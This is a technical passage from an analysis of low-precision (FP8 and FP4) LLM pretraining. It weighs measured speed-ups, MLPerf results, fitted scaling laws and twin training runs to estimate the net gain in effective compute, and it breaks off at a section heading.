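Some of the shortfall from the fourfold peak speed-up comes from the layers that stay in BF16, which make up about 15 per cent of the linear layers in NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe. If the other 85 per cent run four times as fast, the linear layers as a whole take 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of their former time. Even a model made up only of linear layers would therefore train 2.8 times as fast, rather than four.

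Attention takes another large share of each training step. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, NVIDIA moved the inputs of the matrix products in attention from BF16 to FP8. The attention code ran up to 1.3 times as fast, and training sped up by 5 per cent overall. By Amdahl's law, attention must have taken at least a fifth of the step. Faster multiplication speeds up only part of that time, because the softmax inside attention runs on separate hardware. Blackwell Ultra also doubles the speed of that hardware.

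Converting the numbers also takes time, because the chip has to read each tensor from memory and write it back in the shorter format. Narayan and colleagues also had to transpose tensors for the H100, because its FP8 multiplication supports only one memory layout. This extra time can cancel the gain from faster arithmetic. In three of Wang and colleagues' four settings, the forward pass was up to 31 per cent slower in FP8 than in BF16, and all the speed-up came from the backward pass.

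AMD's engineers reduced this overhead by merging the whole conversion, including a Hadamard rotation, into one GPU program, which avoids repeated memory accesses. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) is a more recent paper on this kind of merging. Single-layer speed-ups, such as those Castro and colleagues measured, exclude most of the other work in a training step.

Large runs must also move data between GPUs. When NVIDIA trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,120 GPUs instead of 512, training was only 8.5 times as fast. FP8 and FP4 can reduce some of the traffic between GPUs, but the NVFP4 recipe sums weight gradients across GPUs in FP32, so the gradient traffic doesn't shrink.

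### Time to reach a fixed quality

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. A low-precision run that learns less from each token needs more tokens to reach that quality, so the score reflects both speed and quality and is closer to net gain than throughput is. But the runs last only minutes, so they show little about losses that build up over trillions of tokens.

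The first FP4 entries came from NVIDIA in November 2025. It trained all its language models in NVFP4, except for the last few iterations, which ran in FP8. On the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, performance per GPU rose by 42 per cent from the previous round. NVIDIA credits both NVFP4 and general software improvements for the gain but doesn't separate their effects.

The result still gives a rough upper limit on q and the speedups. If the earlier entry ran its linear layers in FP8 and the entire 42 per cent gain came from FP4, q would be about 0.74, and training would run at 1.59 times the BF16 speed in FP8 and 2.26 times in FP4. The real values are probably lower because some of the gain came from software.

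AMD submitted its first FP4 results to MLPerf Training in June 2026, after using FP8 in the previous round seven months earlier. Arunachalam and colleagues report that MXFP4 and better GPU code improved the score for pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 13 per cent on the same MI355X chip. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), AMD credits its gains to hardware and software as well as MXFP4. Even if MXFP4 produced the whole 13 per cent, the multiplications would have taken only about a quarter of the FP8 step, compared with about a third in NVIDIA's throughput figures. Their share could be larger if the FP4 run needed more tokens to reach the target, which would hide some of the speed-up.

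AMD's other language result improved by 19 per cent but is less relevant to pretraining. It comes from fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its original weights frozen, so training skips one of the three matrix multiplications for those weights. MXFP4 alone did not reach the quality target, so AMD had to finish the run in FP8.

In the same round, GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems at equal scale. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* attributes this to denser FP4 arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit. The denser arithmetic cannot account for all of the speedup, because it multiplies peak FP4 throughput by only 1.5. With q at 0.49, it would make training 1.07 times as fast.

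CoreWeave, a cloud company, submitted the fastest entry for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. It trained the model in MXFP8, without FP4, on 8,192 GB300 GPUs in just over two minutes. MXFP8's peak speed on that chip is a third of FP4's, but this result doesn't prove that FP4 would have been slower.

The evidence is also less independent for FP4 than for FP8, because NVIDIA and AMD, which sell the chips, reported the FP4 throughput and MLPerf gains.

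### Larger models and better software

These measurements may understate what a frontier run would gain, because multiplication should take up a larger share of training time in larger models. In a layer of width d, the number of operations needed to multiply one token by the weights grows in proportion to d², while normalisation and number conversion grow in proportion to d, and attention grows with d times the length of the context. If d doubles and the context stays the same, the other operations halve relative to the weight multiplications.

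Hernández-Cano and colleagues give this explanation for the larger gains of their 8-billion-parameter models, and Wang and colleagues also measured larger gains for their bigger model. Amdahl's law gives the speed ratios that a higher q would bring:

| q | FP8 | FP4 on GB200 | FP4 on GB300 | FP4 relative to FP8 on GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.19 |
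| 0.70 | 1.54 | 2.11 | 2.40 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 4.00 | 1.69 |

FP4 benefits far more than FP8 from a rise in q. FP4 training is 19 per cent faster than FP8 training when q is 0.49 and 69 per cent faster when q is 0.9. So the value of FP4 to a frontier developer depends heavily on q, which few developers publish.

But frontier models differ from an 8-billion-parameter Llama in more than width. They often train on longer contexts, which increases the compute needed for attention. Wang and colleagues measured smaller gains at a context of 32,000 tokens than at 8,000 for both models, although they also changed how they split the work between GPUs. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. This requires a lot of communication between GPUs, and NVIDIA, in its account of the June 2026 MLPerf round, describes training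 deep models of this kind as highly memory-bound. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters can therefore have a lower q than a much smaller dense one.

The case for better software is stronger. In three months of 2026, NVIDIA raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOPS per GPU, or 1.27 times, without changing the chip. This gain is nearly as large as that of MXFP8 over BF16 in NVIDIA's throughput figures. Among the changes for the MLPerf round, overlapping communication with computation added 8 per cent, and balancing the work between groups of GPUs added another 4 per cent.

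Many of these improvements would also speed up BF16 training, and they change s only by changing q. Suppose new software cuts the time spent on everything except the accelerated multiplications by a quarter. BF16 training then becomes 1.15 times as fast, q rises from 0.49 to 0.56, and the FP4 speed ratio rises from 1.58 to 1.73. Faster multiplication code lowers q and s because it shrinks the part of the step that low precision accelerates.

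Developers can also raise q by moving more of the model into low precision. NVIDIA put DeepSeek-V3's attention and output projection in MXFP8 and reports no harm to quality in the benchmark. However, Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw training runs diverge with FP8 attention, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama began to diverge after 6.6 billion tokens. These results suggest that using low precision more widely is riskier in long runs.

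The speeds in Kim and colleagues' example, 1.8 for MXFP8 and 3 for NVFP4, both correspond to a q of 0.89, well above any value in the measurements here and above even the generous limit of 0.74 for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. With speeds of 1.32 and 1.59, FP4's speed advantage over FP8 falls from 1.67 to 1.20, and under their law the switch from NVFP4 to MXFP8 would come at smaller budgets than they calculated.

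## Fitted scaling laws from small controlled experiments

The net gain is the speed ratio multiplied by eff_N and eff_D. To estimate those two fractions, researchers train many small models at different precisions and fit a formula to their losses. The main fits suggest that 8-bit training keeps most of the speed-up. For the step from 8 to 4 bits, the estimated net gain ranges from 0.46, a large drop in effective compute, to about 1.4.

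### Kumar and colleagues' law

Later estimates mostly start from the law that Kumar and colleagues published in November 2024. They trained 465 models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the number of bits separately for the weights, the activations and the attention keys and values, and found that each part lowers the effective number of parameters by its own factor:

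eff_N = (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) · (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) · (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P is the number of bits for each part, and γ measures how sensitive that part is to rounding. Each factor is close to 1 when there are many bits, and it drops increasingly fast as bits are removed. The constants were fitted once on runs with a single part in low precision and once on runs with several, to check that the factors multiply. Both sets of constants predicted losses about equally well.

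The full fit, in the paper's appendix, also has an offset n in each exponent, so each factor is 1 − e^(n − P/γ). The constants are γ = 2.6745 and n = 0.3037 for weights, 2.2102 and 1.4072 for activations, and 0.9578 and 2.4185 for attention. For weights at 8 bits, n − P/γ is 0.3037 − 2.9912 = −2.6875, and 1 − e^(−2.6875) is 0.932. The other factors follow in the same way:

| Bits | Weights | Activations | Attention | eff_N |
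|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.932 | 0.891 | 0.997 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.696 | 0.331 | 0.828 | 0.19 |

If speed is inversely proportional to the number of bits, as their cost model assumes, each halving doubles the speed, and the net gains are:

- from 16 to 8 bits, 2 × 0.828/0.994 = 1.67
- from 8 to 4 bits, 2 × 0.191/0.828 = 0.46

Going from 16 to 4 bits multiplies effective training compute by 0.77, so a developer would do better to stay in 16 bits.

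Two checks support this reading of the constants. The ratio eff_N/P, which is proportional to the net gain, peaks at 7 bits, and Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8. A 4-bit model would also need 1/0.19, or 5.2, times as many parameters to match an unrounded one, which fits their warning that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. (With the sign of the offsets reversed, eff_N at 4 bits would be 0.80, and that warning would make no sense.)

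They also limit their claim to the functional form of the law, and say its constants are "unlikely to be useful" elsewhere because the values depend heavily on the architecture and the dataset.

The 8-bit gain of 1.67 is optimistic because it includes the full speed-up but only part of the loss in quality. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, which is about a third of the computation, and kept the backward pass in 16-bit. Training this way would be at most 1.2 times as fast, and multiplying by 0.833 to account for the lost quality gives 1.00, which is no gain. To get the rest of the speed-up, a developer has to round the backward pass too, and their law doesn't cover how much quality that would lose.

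The 4-bit gain of 0.46 is probably too low for today's formats. Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to integer formats, then tested it on floating-point models of up to 1.7 billion parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. The predictions held until 4 bits, where the floating-point models began to do better than predicted. Their weight experiments also used a crude 4-bit floating-point format, E3M0, which has no mantissa bits and so can represent only powers of two.

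### QuEST and the value of a better rounding method

*QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that a better rounding method can recover most of the quality lost at 4 bits. The method first applies a Hadamard transform to the weights and activations, so that their values roughly follow a bell curve. It then picks the scale factor that minimizes the average squared error for a bell curve, even though this clips a few extreme values. In the backward pass, it ignores gradients for entries that rounding changed a lot, because those gradients are unreliable.

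They trained Llama-style models of 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter, and fitted one multiplier for each precision:

| Bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eff_N | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The multipliers are probably off by at least a couple of per cent, because the 1.02 would otherwise mean that rounding to 8 bits improves a model.

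The multiplier eff_N is 0.70 at 4 bits, compared with 0.19 in Kumar and colleagues' law. Dividing each multiplier by its number of bits gives 0.175 at 4 bits, 0.143 at 3, 0.128 at 8 and 0.063 at 16. Panferov and colleagues set out to measure which precision gives the most quality for a given serving cost, and by this calculation it is 4 bits.

QuEST's results don't show that 4-bit training saves compute. QuEST runs the backward pass in 16 bits, so even on an ideal chip a 4-bit forward pass makes training only 1.33 times as fast, and effective compute is 1.33 × 0.70 = 0.93 times that of BF16. The paper's main comparison also favours low precision because it matches models by memory rather than training compute. The 400-million-parameter 4-bit model, trained on 40 billion tokens, takes up the same memory as the 100-million-parameter BF16 model, trained on 10 billion, but its training run uses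 16 times as many raw operations.

The multipliers give an upper limit on the net gain over 8-bit training. If the backward pass could also run in 4 bits with no further loss in model quality, the gain would be 2 × 0.70/1.02 = 1.37.

### Quartet, with both passes in four bits

Castro and colleagues, largely the same group, then studied the backward pass, fitting the law with separate factors for the two passes, eff_N and eff_D. They first fitted the ordinary constants to baseline runs with four model sizes, from 30 to 200 million parameters, and six ratios of tokens to parameters, from 25 to 800. They then held those constants fixed and found the eff_N and eff_D that best fit the losses of each 4-bit method.

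The paper's own method, Quartet, runs all three matrix multiplications of a linear layer in MXFP4. Its eff_N is 0.64 and its eff_D is 0.94, which multiply to 0.60. If FP4 doubles the speed of FP8, Quartet provides 2 × 0.60 = 1.20 times the effective compute of FP8. The best earlier method tested, LUQ-INT4, has factors of 0.50 and 0.15, so it provides 0.15 times the effective compute of FP8. The FP4 version of LUQ has an eff_N of 0.01, and two other methods were unstable.

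Castro and colleagues also wrote fast code for the method and timed it on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU of the Blackwell generation. For the layers of one transformer block, the forward pass ran up to 2.4 times as fast as in FP8, and the backward pass up to 1.6 times as fast. Weighting the two passes by their shares of the work gives an overall speedup of about 1.8. At that speedup, the net gain falls to 1.8 × 0.60 = 1.08, and it disappears if the speedup drops below 1.66. These timings are sums over individual layers, not measurements of a whole training step.

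These gains assume that FP8 loses nothing relative to BF16. The paper describes its baseline runs as FP8 in one place and BF16 in another, treating the two as interchangeable. If the baseline was BF16 and FP8 is worth only 0.95 of it, Quartet's gain over FP8 rises from 1.20 to 1.27.

A bigger weakness is that the two factors are based on little data, from 30-million-parameter models trained at five token counts of up to 12 billion. When every model has the same size, a lower eff_N raises the loss by nearly the same amount at every token count, and so would a loss floor of the kind that Kim and colleagues found. It is hard to distinguish the two from five runs at one size, yet only a floor would reduce the net gain at larger scales.

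The data efficiency may not be constant either. In a separate experiment that applied the same kind of rounding to only the backward pass, eff_D was 0.85 at 800 tokens per parameter. With that value, the net gain is 1.09 at a speed ratio of 2 and 0.98 at a ratio of 1.8.

Castro and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, mainly to show that the method stays stable. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 17.77, compared with 16.40 for BF16, so its loss was higher by ln(17.77/16.40) = 0.080. With the factors 0.64 and 0.94, their fitted law predicts an increase of only 0.02 for a run of about 3 billion tokens, the length implied by a BF16 loss of 2.80 at this size. To explain the whole gap, eff_D would have to be about 0.70 instead of 0.94, and the net gain over FP8 would be 0.90.

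That calculation extrapolates the law to a model 35 times larger than any in the fit, and the 7-billion-parameter run used an unusually low learning rate, so we can't conclude from it that the method loses at scale. Still, that run is the only point in the paper far outside the fitted range, and it did worse than the law predicts.

### Why the four-bit estimates disagree

Rounding activations explains most of the difference between Kumar and colleagues' result and the later ones. In their law, 4-bit activations alone cut the effective number of parameters to a third of the actual number, while 4-bit weights alone cut it to 70 per cent. If rounding activations did no damage at either precision, this fraction (eff_N) would be 0.58 at 4 bits and 0.93 at 8, and the net gain from moving from 8 to 4 bits would be 2 × 0.58/0.93 = 1.24, almost the same as Quartet's 1.20.

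Kumar and colleagues gave each activation tensor a single scale factor, the arrangement most vulnerable to outliers, but gave weights one per channel. This coarser scaling explains at most part of why activations did worse than weights, because they still did worse when both had the same kind of scaling.

Newer methods control outliers with small blocks, Hadamard rotation or both. QuEST reached 0.70 with integers and one scale factor per row or column, so small blocks weren't essential. Rotation explains only part of the improvement. When Panferov and colleagues removed it, all the low-precision results got worse, but training remained stable and 4-bit models still gave the best loss for their size. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from choosing the scale factor better and ignoring unreliable gradients.

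In the backward pass, small errors matter less than biased ones. Castro and colleagues compared ways of rounding to MXFP4 after a Hadamard rotation, in one pass at a time:

| Rounding | Mean squared error | eff_N (forward pass only) | eff_D (backward pass only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0284 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| To the nearest value | 0.0140 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| QuEST | 0.0135 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

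Quartet uses QuEST's rounding in the forward pass because it has the lowest error, and stochastic rounding in the backward pass, where it works best because its errors average out. Stochastic rounding doubles the squared error, which makes it the worst choice for the forward pass, while QuEST's rounding would waste four-fifths of the data if used in the backward pass.

The efficiency factors apply to a complete training recipe, so 4-bit training has no single eff_N. The 4-bit methods that Castro and colleagues tested have eff_N values from 0.01 to 0.64.

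### Later fits and better recipes

Quartet's factors are for MXFP4, but NVFP4 is more accurate. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both formats. The MXFP4 run needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion, so MXFP4 had a data efficiency of 0.74 relative to NVFP4. If the same ratio applied to Quartet, switching to NVFP4 would raise the product of its factors from 0.60 to 0.82, and the net gain over FP8 at a speed ratio of 2 would be 1.64. This estimate is rough because it combines results from very different models and recipes.

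Better rounding should help further. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) replaces stochastic rounding with a method called MS-EDEN, which rotates the numbers randomly, rounds each to the nearest value, and multiplies each block by a correction that removes the bias. The corrections usually lie between 0.94 and 1.06. NVFP4's 8-bit scale factors are too coarse to represent them accurately, because neighbouring values are about 6 per cent apart, so the method applies stochastic rounding to the scale factors only. The result is unbiased and has a squared error of 0.0094 on normally distributed data, compared with 0.0235 when every number is rounded stochastically.

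Panferov and colleagues tested Quartet II on models with up to 1.9 billion parameters, trained on up to 38 billion tokens, and it beat earlier NVFP4 recipes. They say those earlier recipes still lose noticeable accuracy relative to FP8 and 16-bit training. Lower rounding error should raise the efficiency factors, but the size of the increase can't be calculated from the error alone.

*1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) fitted a scaling law to larger models and found nearly the same effect of weight precision as Kumar and colleagues did. The models had 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, were trained on up to 50 billion tokens, and used a scale factor for every 64 weights. The fit gives an eff_N of 0.67 for 4-bit integer weights and 0.89 for 8-bit ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.93 from Kumar and colleagues' law. Maskey and colleagues attribute the pessimism of earlier work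 partly to the lack of such per-block scale factors, but their own integer estimates are slightly lower. A 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, chosen to match the weights, does slightly better, at 0.72. Because they rounded only the weights, training was no faster, so there is no net gain to calculate. But their result supports the view that activations, not weights, caused the very low 4-bit estimate.

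One law implies that the damage gets worse as training goes on. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) models the effect of rounding as an extra loss of

c · D^β/N^α, where c = log₂k / (g · (x + 0.5)^δ · (y + 0.5)^ν)

Here x and y are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, k is the number of values that share a scale factor, and g, δ and ν are fitted constants. Adding this to the ordinary size penalty, A/N^α, gives

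eff_N = (1 + (c/A) · D^β)^(−1/α)

So eff_N falls as the number of tokens D rises, and the multiplication rule no longer gives a single net gain for each format. For a model of fixed size, training on more data even makes the model worse past a certain number of tokens, because the rounding penalty then grows by more than the ordinary data penalty shrinks.

The formula also gives the best way to divide the bits between x and y. With one bit for the sign, x + 0.5 and y + 0.5 always add up to P, the total number of bits. The penalty is smallest when each takes a fixed share of P, and c is then proportional to P^−(δ+ν). Halving the number of bits therefore multiplies the penalty by 2^(δ+ν), whatever the starting number. In Kumar and colleagues' law, by contrast, going from 16 to 8 bits does little harm and going from 8 to 4 does a great deal.

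The table compares the fits at an ideal doubling of speed and at the speed ratios from NVIDIA's throughput figures, 1.32 for FP8 over BF16 and 1.20 for FP4 over FP8. The QuEST rows are upper limits because they assume the backward pass can run in low precision without reducing model quality.

| Fit | Step | Efficiency | Net gain, speed doubled | Net gain, measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 16 to 8 bits | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.10 |
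| Panferov and colleagues, QuEST | 16 to 8 bits | 1.02 | 2.04 | 1.35 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 8 to 4 bits | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Panferov and colleagues, QuEST | 8 to 4 bits | 0.69 | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| Castro and colleagues, Quartet | FP8 to MXFP4 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Quartet, adjusted for NVFP4 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 0.98 |

At the measured speeds, FP8 still gives a gain, but FP4 gives none over FP8. The last column probably understates the gain from FP4. NVIDIA measured its FP4 speed with some layers left in BF16, which slows training but protects quality, while the efficiencies come from models with every linear layer in 4 bits. A developer would get either a speed ratio above 1.20 or a higher efficiency than the table shows. The column also assumes that frontier runs spend the same share of their time outside the accelerated multiplications as NVIDIA's test did.

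### How far the fits can be trusted

All these laws come from very small training runs. Quartet's efficiency factors come from runs of at most 2.2 × 10^18 operations, about 270,000 times fewer than Chinchilla's. The largest run in Kumar and colleagues' main grid could have used about 3.4 × 10^19 operations, 17,000 times fewer than Chinchilla's. When a law is extrapolated that far, a slight error in its form can matter more than the fitted constants.

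The data do not determine which formula is right. Kumar and colleagues tried six on their weight-rounding runs and measured how much of the variation in held-out losses each explained. A formula with only eff_N explained 82 per cent, one with only eff_D explained 74 per cent, and one with separate eff_N and eff_D explained 84 per cent. They chose the eff_N formula because it has fewer constants and is easier to interpret. The choice between the top two matters mainly when the model size is fixed.

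Simulated runs also leave out the time that rotations and careful rounding take. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which tests FP4 formats for Huawei's chips, says this extra high-precision work can become a significant bottleneck at scale. Castro and colleagues write that a direct implementation of Quartet would have been slower than unrounded 16-bit training. They got their speed-up only after merging the rotation, rounding and scaling into one GPU program. A recipe's efficiency and speed ratio therefore have to come from the same version of the recipe.

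The fits also measure quality only by loss. Maskey and colleagues cite evidence that even moderate rounding can noticeably harm a model's performance on text generation tasks, and a small change in average loss may not reveal this harm.

Short runs can even make the wrong recipe look better. In Castro and colleagues' experiments, rounding gradients to the nearest value worked better than stochastic rounding up to about 400 tokens per parameter, but worse beyond that. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found the same problem at a larger scale when they compared NVFP4 recipes on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, while no run in Kumar and colleagues' main grid was longer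 than 26 billion.

Some failures don't appear in small runs. A close variant of Agrusa and colleagues' best recipe had trained small models with every linear layer in NVFP4. When they tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15 per cent of the layers in BF16, it ran to 1 trillion. No scaling law fitted to successful small runs could have predicted this, and keeping those layers in BF16 slows training considerably. On a chip where FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 and four times as fast as BF16, leaving 15 per cent of the work in BF16 cuts the best possible speed ratio over a full FP8 run from 2 to 1.38. The FP4 run then has to keep more than 72 per cent of the FP8 run's effective compute to beat it, instead of more than 50 per cent.

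## Long training runs compared with a higher-precision twin

A developer can measure how much low precision reduces model quality at full scale by training the same large model twice, with the same data and settings, and changing only the number format. Both runs have the same raw operation count. If their final losses differ by more than random variation would explain, the format caused the difference.

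Agrusa and colleagues trained two models three times each with the same NVFP4 recipe. After 1 trillion tokens, the losses for each model differed by at most about 0.06 per cent between repeats. One low-precision run and one higher-precision twin are therefore enough to detect a loss gap of 1 per cent.

Few long training runs have a higher-precision twin, because training the second model doubles the cost. NVIDIA has published two very large pairs. One is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, once in MXFP8 and once in BF16. The other is a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. Each run took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which is more than Chinchilla's training took and about 20,000 times as many as the largest run in Kumar and colleagues' main grid.

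A pair of runs measures only the gap in loss between them. To find the net gain in effective compute, one has to convert that gap into lost compute and compare the result with the speedup from lower precision.

### FP8 against BF16

In the 15-trillion-token comparison, Mishra and colleagues found that the MXFP8 model's validation perplexity stayed within 0.5 per cent of the BF16 model's throughout training. That is a difference in loss of at most 0.005, or about 0.25 per cent at a loss of 2. The models' scores also matched on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on the average of nine reasoning benchmarks.

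DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reached a similar result on Hopper chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares FP8 with BF16 training on two mixture-of-experts models. The smaller had 16 billion parameters in total and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had 230 billion and trained on about 0.9 trillion. In both cases the loss gap stayed below 0.25 per cent.

DeepSeek's engineers consider a gap below 0.25 per cent well within the range of training randomness. But a gap of 0.25 per cent would be four times the largest difference between Agrusa and colleagues' repeated runs. Those runs used different models, and 0.25 per cent is the upper limit across all of training, so the gap at the end may have been smaller. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 has no BF16 twin. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that exhaustive tests at full size would have cost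 too much.

If the true gap in loss is zero, the net gain of FP8 over BF16 is the full speed-up NVIDIA measured, a factor of 1.32. If the gap is 0.25 per cent at a loss of 2, the loss formula from earlier gives a net gain of between 1.14 and 1.19, depending on the Chinchilla constants used.

FP8 could even reduce effective compute for a small model trained on a lot of text. With the refitted constants, an 8-billion-parameter BF16 model trained on only two-thirds of 15 trillion tokens could reach a loss just 0.005 higher than with all of them, which is about 0.5 per cent worse in perplexity. So if the MXFP8 model had been 0.5 per cent worse, a developer who couldn't change the model's size would have lost more than FP8's speed-up gained. There's no sign that the gap was that large, but "within 0.5 per cent" doesn't rule it out.

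### How FP8 training fails

These close matches depend on the recipe's details. DeepSeek gives each token's activations and gradients a separate scale factor for every 128 channels (coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers). It gives weights one scale factor per 128-by-128 block. Square blocks would have been simpler for the gradients too, because the same grouping would have worked for both backward multiplications.

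When DeepSeek scaled gradients in square blocks on a 16-billion-parameter model, in a run of about 300 billion tokens, training diverged. Its engineers suspect this happened because gradients vary greatly in size from one token to the next. Each block puts 128 tokens under one scale factor, so a single token with huge gradients can cause the gradients of the others to be rounded towards zero.

The way the chip adds up products also affects accuracy. DeepSeek found that its NVIDIA H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when summing FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2 per cent. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the partial sum into 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

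Some FP8 problems appear only in larger models. Older FP8 recipes used E5M2 for gradients because it has a wider range than E4M3. Mishra and colleagues trained models in MXFP8 on 1 trillion tokens with each gradient format. The 843-million-parameter model did equally well with either, but the 8-billion-parameter model was substantially worse with E5M2.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write custom code if earlier FP8 schemes had been stable enough to save money. It also warns that developers may tune a new scheme to familiar architectures and settings. The evidence of a near-zero gap therefore supports particular FP8 recipes, and a developer can't assume that another recipe will do as well.

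### NVFP4 over 10 trillion tokens

The 12-billion-parameter pair in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* is a harder test because the reference run uses FP8. The model is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which use less compute to pass information between tokens.

NVIDIA kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, constant for the first 80 per cent of training and then reduced it. The loss gap stayed below 1 per cent while the rate was constant and widened to slightly above 1.5 per cent by the end. Agrusa and colleagues saw the same widening in both of their models.

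A likely reason is that large updates make the weights jitter, which raises the loss in both runs and hides some of the increase caused by rounding. The jitter fades as the updates shrink, but the rounding error remains. Whatever the cause, a comparison that stops before the learning rate falls will probably understate the final gap.

NVIDIA kept 16 per cent of the linear layers in BF16, which may have been more than it needed. In an experiment that branched off after 3.43 trillion tokens, training stayed stable with only the last four of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, rather than the first two and the last eight, though the loss was somewhat worse. The loss also got worse when NVIDIA removed the stochastic rounding, the Hadamard transform or the shared scaling that gives the forward and backward passes the same rounded weights.

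### What a gap of 1.5 per cent costs

In NVIDIA's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, after 1 trillion tokens the NVFP4 model's loss was about 1.5 per cent above the BF16 model's, and the MXFP4 model's was about 2.5 per cent above it. The MXFP4 model took 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss the NVFP4 model had at 1 trillion, so removing about one percentage point of the gap took 36 per cent more tokens.

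Suppose every further point costs the same. Closing a gap of 1.5 per cent would then take

1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.59

times as many tokens. NVIDIA's measured speed for NVFP4 is also 1.59 times that of BF16, so the extra training would use up the entire speed-up and leave a net gain of 1.00.

This extrapolation is rough and isn't NVIDIA's. The published gaps are approximate. If the two FP4 formats were really 0.9 points apart, the net gain would be 0.95, and if they were 1.1 points apart, it would be 1.05. Closing the last part of the gap may also take more extra tokens than closing the first, because extra tokens reduce only the part of the loss that comes from limited data. But a developer who can enlarge the model as well as the dataset should need less extra compute. For a BF16 loss of 2, the Chinchilla formula gives a lower net gain, between 0.68 and 0.87.

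The result is worse for a developer who already trains in FP8. NVFP4 is only 1.20 times as fast as FP8 in NVIDIA's measurements, so applying the same compute penalty of 1.59 for a 1.5 per cent gap leaves 1.20/1.59, or 0.76, times the effective compute of FP8. This estimate is even less certain because it applies a penalty from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens to a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion.

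The two NVFP4 gaps also help test whether FP4 leaves a loss floor, as Kim and colleagues' law implies. The 12-billion-parameter run used 15 times as many operations as the 8-billion-parameter one. If rounding only wasted a fixed share of the parameters or tokens, a gap of 1.5 per cent in the smaller model would shrink to between 0.7 and 1.35 per cent in the larger, using the refitted Chinchilla constants.

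The larger model's gap was slightly above 1.5 per cent, measured against FP8, which may itself be a little worse than BF16. This fits a floor on the gap better than a fixed loss of efficiency, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models, with different training data and different layers kept in BF16.

### Switching to higher precision near the end

NVIDIA found that the 12-billion-parameter model could recover the lost quality by finishing training in BF16. When NVIDIA switched both the forward and backward passes from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, just after the learning rate began to fall, the final loss matched that of the FP8 run.

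Most of the improvement came from the forward pass. Switching only that pass to BF16 cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent, although the switch moved just 6 per cent of the run's total computation to BF16. Switching only the backward pass didn't help. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that the forward-pass floor matters more.

A late switch gives up some speed. With both passes in BF16 for the last 18 per cent of the tokens, the run as a whole is

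1/(0.82/1.59 + 0.18) = 1.44

times as fast as BF16, or 1.09 times as fast as FP8. The table compares the options, using Amdahl's law to estimate the speed when only the forward pass switches and a price of 36 per cent more tokens for each point of remaining gap.

| Last 18 per cent of training | Loss gap to FP8 | Speed relative to FP8 | Net gain over FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 throughout | 1.5% | 1.20 | 0.76 |
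| Forward pass in BF16 | 0.5% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Both passes in BF16 | about 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

By this estimate, switching both passes turns NVFP4 from a net loss into a gain of 9 per cent over FP8. NVIDIA suggests that MXFP8 might also work for the final phase. If it closed the gap equally well, the run would be 1.16 times as fast as an FP8 run. That figure would rise to 1.28 if multiplications took 70 per cent of a BF16 training step, instead of the 49 per cent that NVIDIA's speeds imply.

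Switching to higher precision even later keeps more of the run in low precision but closes less of the loss gap. When NVIDIA switched for only the last part of training, less than 1 per cent of the run, the loss improved markedly but remained slightly above the FP8 run's. The engineers attribute the remaining gap to a learning rate that was by then too low for the weights to adjust fully.

### Better recipes for FP4

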